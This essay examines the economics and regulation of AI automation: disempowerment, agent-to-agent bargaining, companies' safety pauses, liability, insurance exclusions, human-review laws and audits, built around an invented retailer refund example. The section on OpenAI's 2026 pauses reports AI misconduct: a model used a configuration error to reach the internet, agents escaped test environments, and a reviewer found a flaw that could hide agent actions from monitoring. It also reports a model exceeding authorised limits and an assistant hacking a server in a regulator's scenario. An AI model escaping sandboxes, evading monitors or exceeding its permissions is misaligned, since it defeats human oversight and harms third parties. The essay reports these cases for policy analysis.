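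If AI did most of the work, people would have less influence as workers and consumers. A strike would no longer stop production, and households would have less to spend unless the government supported them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their profits to influence the law, making it harder for voters to correct the economy. Firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. The mildest outcome is that people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and the worst is that they can't afford food or land because AI systems use the same resources more profitably.

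Pensioners show that people can keep their influence without working, but not that they could if hardly anybody worked. They do little paid work, yet many governments spend more on them than on any other group, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could point out that pensioners live among people whose work is still necessary. Those workers all expect to grow old, and many have elderly parents. Existing states also rely on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders.

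Oil states are a closer comparison. Several Gulf monarchies get most of their income from oil rather than from taxing their citizens, and give them generous benefits but little political power. Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy. Its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens' work. This suggests that rules made before a windfall can last, which is a reason to settle who controls and benefits from AI before governments stop needing workers.

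Another objection is that people own the companies. If AI systems do what their owners want, power will stay with people, though perhaps with very few of them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners who insist on making decisions themselves will fall behind those who leave them to AI. Whether that happens depends on how much a company loses by keeping a person involved. The loss would be ruinous in a trading race but is much smaller in most offices.

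Voters might also notice the change and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because a company that gains from replacing people will use its money to influence politicians and public opinion. But they don't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. Firms had replaced few workers by late 2026, so nobody can yet observe what institutions do when they no longer need people. People could lose a real source of influence, but Kulveit and colleagues don't establish that votes and ownership would fail to replace it.

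### Agents that negotiate with each other

Competition on speed could spread from trading to everyday bargaining. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, predict what they call high-frequency negotiation. They imagine two people whose AI assistants are both trying to book the same hotel room for the same night. The assistants bargain with the hotel's agent and with each other. One gives way, and the other pays it compensation to spend on a later request.

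Tomašev and colleagues cite an early study which found that more capable assistants got better deals for their users. Assistants can also exchange far more offers than people can. Users may therefore want an assistant that bargains faster and more often than other people's, and those people will want to catch up. Tomašev and colleagues think this kind of negotiation could become as important to society as high-frequency trading is now.

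They say that people often couldn't supervise such a market in real time, and that a crash in it could spread to the rest of the economy. They cite the 2010 crash as a warning, though its causes are more disputed than they suggest. Their concern applies even if no single agent is faulty. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a similar point using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when the parts of a complex system depend closely on each other, small failures can combine into a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended.

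The prediction is plausible for scarce goods whose prices change quickly, such as the last hotel room in a busy city. It is less convincing where being first brings no advantage. If a hotel collected requests for an hour and then gave the room to the highest bidder, as a batch auction does with shares, an assistant would gain nothing by replying within a millisecond. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions, along with separate currencies for agents and limits on how easily trouble in agent markets could spread to ordinary ones. Language models are also still far too slow to bargain at the speed of trading programs.

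For the refund office, the number of attempts could matter more than their speed. A customer's assistant could reword the same claim a thousand times until the retailer's system approved one version, while a person would give up after two or three attempts. The retailer could prevent this by allowing only one claim and one appeal per order, but customers with inexperienced assistants might then use up their chances on a badly written claim.

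### Whether firms can resist the pressure

AI developers compete as hard as almost any firms, so their behaviour is a useful test of whether competition makes caution impossible. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if its models reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but many people understood it as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever its competitors did.

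Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It now separates what it will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It would still delay a highly capable model if all its close competitors had strong safeguards and it did not. It would also delay one if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead.

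Anthropic's change is direct evidence that expected competition can weaken a safety commitment. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The company also gave as reasons that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had become dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The change also suits a business that earns money from new models, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

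Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals. If each adopts strong safeguards only after all the others have, they may all wait. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, raises the related concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The paper still argues that it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

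Competition had also helped spread the original policy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that its own policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. Anthropic could afford those filters, and companies seem willing to copy a rival's safeguard when it is cheap and improves their reputation. This doesn't show whether they would copy a year's delay.

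OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

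OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review, found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this.

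These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its research for a week or two in the middle of a race, but not that it could stop for a year. The safeguards that followed may be a harder test, because OpenAI has to keep paying for them while a rival that doesn't monitor its models avoids that expense. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

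Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had given up its promise to pause. A company may therefore stop when it sees a specific danger even if it has refused to commit to stopping in advance. It may also make that commitment and then not stop, so a written policy is a poor guide to what a company will do.

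OpenAI gave up more in September, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company that shelves a finished product loses sales as well as time, but OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November, so it probably lost weeks of sales rather than its competitive position.

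Competition clearly makes it harder for companies to be cautious, but these decisions suggest that they can resist the pressure. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since agents that break into other companies' systems can damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. It had learned of the problem within days, and everyone could see whose agents were responsible. A retailer whose system wrongly refuses refunds may get no such warning, and the customers it turns down may never learn that software made the decision.

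## Rules that make firms bear the cost of unsafe automation

A retailer can make more money by dropping a safeguard that is worth far more than it costs, if most of the benefit goes to its customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the refund system gets 4% of claims wrong and each error does $50 of harm to the retailer and $150 to its customers. As before, the system costs $1 a claim, and a review costs $1.50 and catches 60% of errors. A clerk costs $5 a claim and gets 2% wrong.

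| Cost per claim (invented) | To the retailer | To the retailer and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, no review | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| AI system with review | $3.30 | $5.70 |
| Clerk decides | $6.00 | $9.00 |

Dropping the review saves the retailer 30 cents a claim, or $60,000 a year, but costs its customers $3.60 a claim, or $720,000 a year.

A rule can change this choice without making the retailer pay the full cost of its errors. The retailer would keep the review if each error cost it more than $62.50, which is only $12.50 more than it pays now. An automation tax wouldn't help, because the retailer would owe the same tax on reviewed and unreviewed claims.

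### Making the firm pay for the harm

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. If the retailer had to pay its customers the full $150 for every error, its costs would match the right-hand column and it would keep the review. Its decision would also change as the technology improved. At a 1% error rate, a review costs more than the harm it prevents, so a liable retailer would rightly drop it.

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistake concerns a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused the refund.

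In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

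Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and replied that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. People often attribute the tribunal's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* does.

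The reasoning seems right, but the Air Canada case is a weak precedent. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and the airline defended itself badly, relying on the terms of its contract without providing a copy of them.

US courts have since let several cases against AI companies proceed without deciding who should pay. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday, which sells screening software to employers. The theory, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, is that Workday acted as the employers' agent. A review by the law firm Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida court let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in 2025. A developer may therefore have to defend itself in court, but these rulings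 don't show that it will lose.

### The retailer or the developer

The company that uses an AI system is usually easier to hold responsible than the company that supplies it. Dickinson Wright says an influential summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a firm can't escape responsibility by claiming that its software acted alone. One large AI provider's updated terms also make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

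For refund claims, the retailer should probably bear the cost, because it decides whether to review. If the developer had to pay the customers' $150 instead, and added $6 to the price of every claim to cover it, the retailer would pay $9.00 without review and $9.30 with it. It would therefore go back to its clerks at $6.00, and the total cost would still be $9.00 a claim. The developer could offer a discount to retailers that review, but it would have to find out which ones actually do.

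Developer liability makes more sense for faults that only the developer can fix, such as a model's tendency to break into other companies' systems. In October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that could make both developers and the businesses running agents liable for hacking by those agents, including under criminal law. The bill would fill a gap, since existing hacking laws generally require intent, but it wouldn't affect cases such as a wrongly refused refund.

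### Harm that liability misses

Few people will sue over $150. The retailer would keep its review if at least one in 12 wronged customers claimed the full amount and won, but even that rate may be too high to expect. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$650.88, and had saved a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer denied a refund by the system may have no evidence except the refusal.

Larger awards could make up for wronged customers who never claim. If only one in 50 came forward, an award of $625 would cost the retailer the same $12.50 per error. Courts usually award only what a person lost, so legislators would have to set the larger sum, and to do so they would have to guess how many people claim. Customers could also sue as a group, though many US companies' terms require them to give up that right. A public prosecutor or consumer agency can act for everyone at once, but must notice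 the problem first.

AI agents also make it harder to establish fault. The Business Times describes an example from a May 2026 discussion paper by a working group convened by the Singapore regulator IMDA. A woman tells her AI assistant to book a class at midnight, but the server that holds her data is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks the server and leaks other people's information. The model's developer, the toolmaker, the cloud company and the user each controlled part of what happened, and each can argue that it couldn't have foreseen the rest. A rule that made one of them pay regardless of fault would settle who is liable, but it might be unfair to that party.

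A harm can also be too large for the firm to pay for, in which case economists call the firm judgment-proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has $5 million and its AI agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $50 million of harm. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $200,000 a year, which is worth paying because the expected harm is $500,000 a year. But the firm can't lose more than its $5 million, so the safeguard saves it only $50,000 a year, and the firm doesn't buy it.

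### What insurance can do

Compulsory insurance could change the judgment-proof firm's choice. An insurer liable for the whole $50 million would charge at least $500,000 a year without the safeguard and much less with it, so the firm would save money by installing it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a congressional event in October discussed such a scheme for catastrophic AI risks, based on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires US nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident.

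Insurance weakens the incentive that liability created if every firm pays the same premium, so the premium has to depend on how careful the firm is. Some insurers do check this. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an article from *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that insurers often run simulated tests of an AI system before covering it, which amounts to an audit. In the refund office, a premium discount of just over 30 cents a claim would be enough to make keeping the review worthwhile.

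However, insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Most business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, and the insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls into this "silent" category. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for US insurers, published forms that exclude AI that produces text or images (generative AI). Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by the end of July 2026 a count of state filings had found 4,078 records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them in force.

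A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, so these numbers don't show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, told a regulator it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, from the law firm Hunton, describes the rollout so far as limited.

The exclusions can be very broad. ISO's widest form removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. In Rosanes's example, a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate might lose cover for a later claim on that job. A wrongly refused refund isn't an injury or property damage, so this form would hardly affect the refund office. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a wider exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to almost any use of AI and is meant for professional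 and directors' liability policies.

Insurers worry most about many customers failing together. An Aon executive told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They can't easily price the risk that a fault in a popular model will lead to thousands of claims at once. This risk arises when every retailer buys the same system.

Specialist insurance for AI exists but is small by comparison. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. Hunton warns that some of the new policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, or exclude systems that the customer can't explain. Read strictly, that exclusion would rule out most language models.

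When an insurer excludes losses caused by AI, the firm bears them itself. A large company may then take more care, but a firm with few assets may carry on as before, and the people it harms may get nothing. The exclusions therefore strengthen the case for compulsory insurance, but they also make it harder to introduce because firms can't buy cover that insurers don't sell.

### Laws that require a person

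Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has a legal or similarly serious effect, such as a refusal of credit. A firm can still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly agrees. If the firm relies on a contract or the person's agreement, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

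Article 22 binds the retailer because the retailer decides how to use the personal data. In 2023 the EU's top court also applied the article to a credit-scoring company, because lenders relied so heavily on its scores. A refused $40 refund probably isn't serious enough for Article 22 to apply, so it wouldn't change the retailer's choice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design each "high-risk" system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the firm using such a system to assign trained people with real authority to oversee it. The high-risk list includes hiring and credit decisions but not shop refunds.

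These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, says the law was meant to reduce the burden on business and deal with problems in putting the Act into practice. One such problem was that the technical standards developers were supposed to follow weren't ready. But the delay also gives employers another 16 months to use hiring software without these safeguards.

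California's new law covers a narrower set of decisions. From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on software, it must tell the employee and have a person corroborate the result with evidence such as personnel files or the employee's work. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily". The law binds the employer, not the company that made the software.

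The law doesn't protect workers replaced by software. It doesn't apply if the retailer lays off its clerks because the refund system does their work, as long as managers choose whom to dismiss. It would apply if the retailer used software to score its remaining reviewers on speed and dismissed the slowest.

### Reviews that exist only on paper

Suppose a law required a person to approve every refund decision but nobody checked how. A careful review costs $1.50, while clicking "approve" after 12 seconds costs 10 cents and catches nothing. The retailer would choose the quick approval because it would pay $3.10 a claim instead of $3.30. The total cost would be $9.10 a claim, slightly more than with no law.

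California's legislators seem to have anticipated this. An employer can't use a result that the reviewer doesn't corroborate. Once someone shows that software played a part in a dismissal, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the software. That helps employees, who rarely know how a system reached its result.

The penalty is a weaker part of the law. Suppose that properly corroborating a dismissal costs an employer $150, an invented figure. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so if that were the only risk, a selfish employer would skip the check unless it expected to be caught more than 30% of the time. The real risk is higher because public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal costs. Employees have no separate right to sue, although National Law Review expects some to try through another California statute.

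US state insurance regulators have drafted a better test of whether a review is real. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes guidance for officials who examine insurers' use of AI. Under this guidance, examiners check whether the reviewer can reverse a decision and sometimes does, whether the reviewer is qualified to judge the system, and whether the insurer can show that the process works, for example with records of how often reviewers overrule the system. Since a low override rate can mean either a good system or a careless reviewer, examiners should also ask for results from tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors.

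Even a genuine review can cost too much. If the refund system's error rate fell to 1%, a law that still required careful review of every claim would waste $60,000 a year. Paperwork also costs small firms more per claim. Records and notices costing $60,000 a year would add 30 cents a claim for an office with 200,000 claims, and $3 for one with 20,000.

Similar objections shaped the California law. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025 over its "unfocused notification requirements". Business groups had complained of extra burdens and expense, particularly for small firms that use contractors. The 2026 version no longer requires employers to tell staff before using such software, and it excludes gig workers, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. Dropping the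 advance notice saves employers money, but an employee may now learn about the software only when dismissed.

### Audits

In an audit, an outsider checks the firm's claims about its system. Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to undergo audits. Auditing a developer can reveal dangerous abilities or weak security in a model that thousands of businesses use, but not that one retailer wrote its returns policy badly or stopped reviewing claims, so it wouldn't change the refund office's choice.

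New York City put its audit duty on employers instead. Since 2023, employers there that use software to screen job applicants have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In 2024 a team led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, and the law covers only software that carries substantial weight in the decision. Employers judge that themselves, so an outsider can't tell who is breaking the law.

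An audit of the refund office would have to measure the errors that remain after review, by having independent clerks decide a sample of claims again. The retailer would also need a reason to care about the result, such as a fine, a higher insurance premium or bad publicity. Checking only that the office had a review policy would miss the problem, as Knight Capital's compliance check did when it confirmed that existing controls worked.

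### A checklist for an automated decision

Many firms don't have even basic rules for their AI systems. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) looked at 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings. Only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it, though others may have one they didn't mention.

A $40 refund doesn't need every safeguard, but six questions cover the main ways an automated decision can go wrong:

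1. **What is the most the system can do or spend?** A hard limit contains faults that nobody foresaw. It has to be part of the payment software or the access rights, because an agent may ignore a written instruction.
2. **Who checks a decision before it takes effect, and how many errors do they catch?** This addresses ordinary mistakes, and matters most when nobody can reverse the decision. The firm should know the share of errors caught as well as the number of approvals.
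3. **Did the system start with a small share of the work?** A gradual start limits the damage from faults that appear only in real use. The firm should repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model, since Aldridge and Krawciw point out that such a change can alter results without setting off any alarm.
4. **What stops the system automatically?** An automatic stop deals with failures that spread faster than a person can react. In the refund office, it should respond to a sudden rise in refusals as well as in payments. Aldridge and Krawciw advise against relying on a model's own report of how confident it is.
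5. **Who can do the work if the system stops?** Trained staff protect the firm against an outage or a supplier that withdraws its model. They also make managers more willing to switch off a system that is behaving strangely. The firm can test this by having people handle a day's claims without the software.
6. **Who pays for a wrong decision, and can they afford it?** This addresses harm to people outside the firm. The answer should name a company, and somebody should check its contracts, its assets and the exclusions in its insurance. In the refund office that company is the retailer, which can easily afford $150 but may never have to pay it unless customers have a cheap way to claim.
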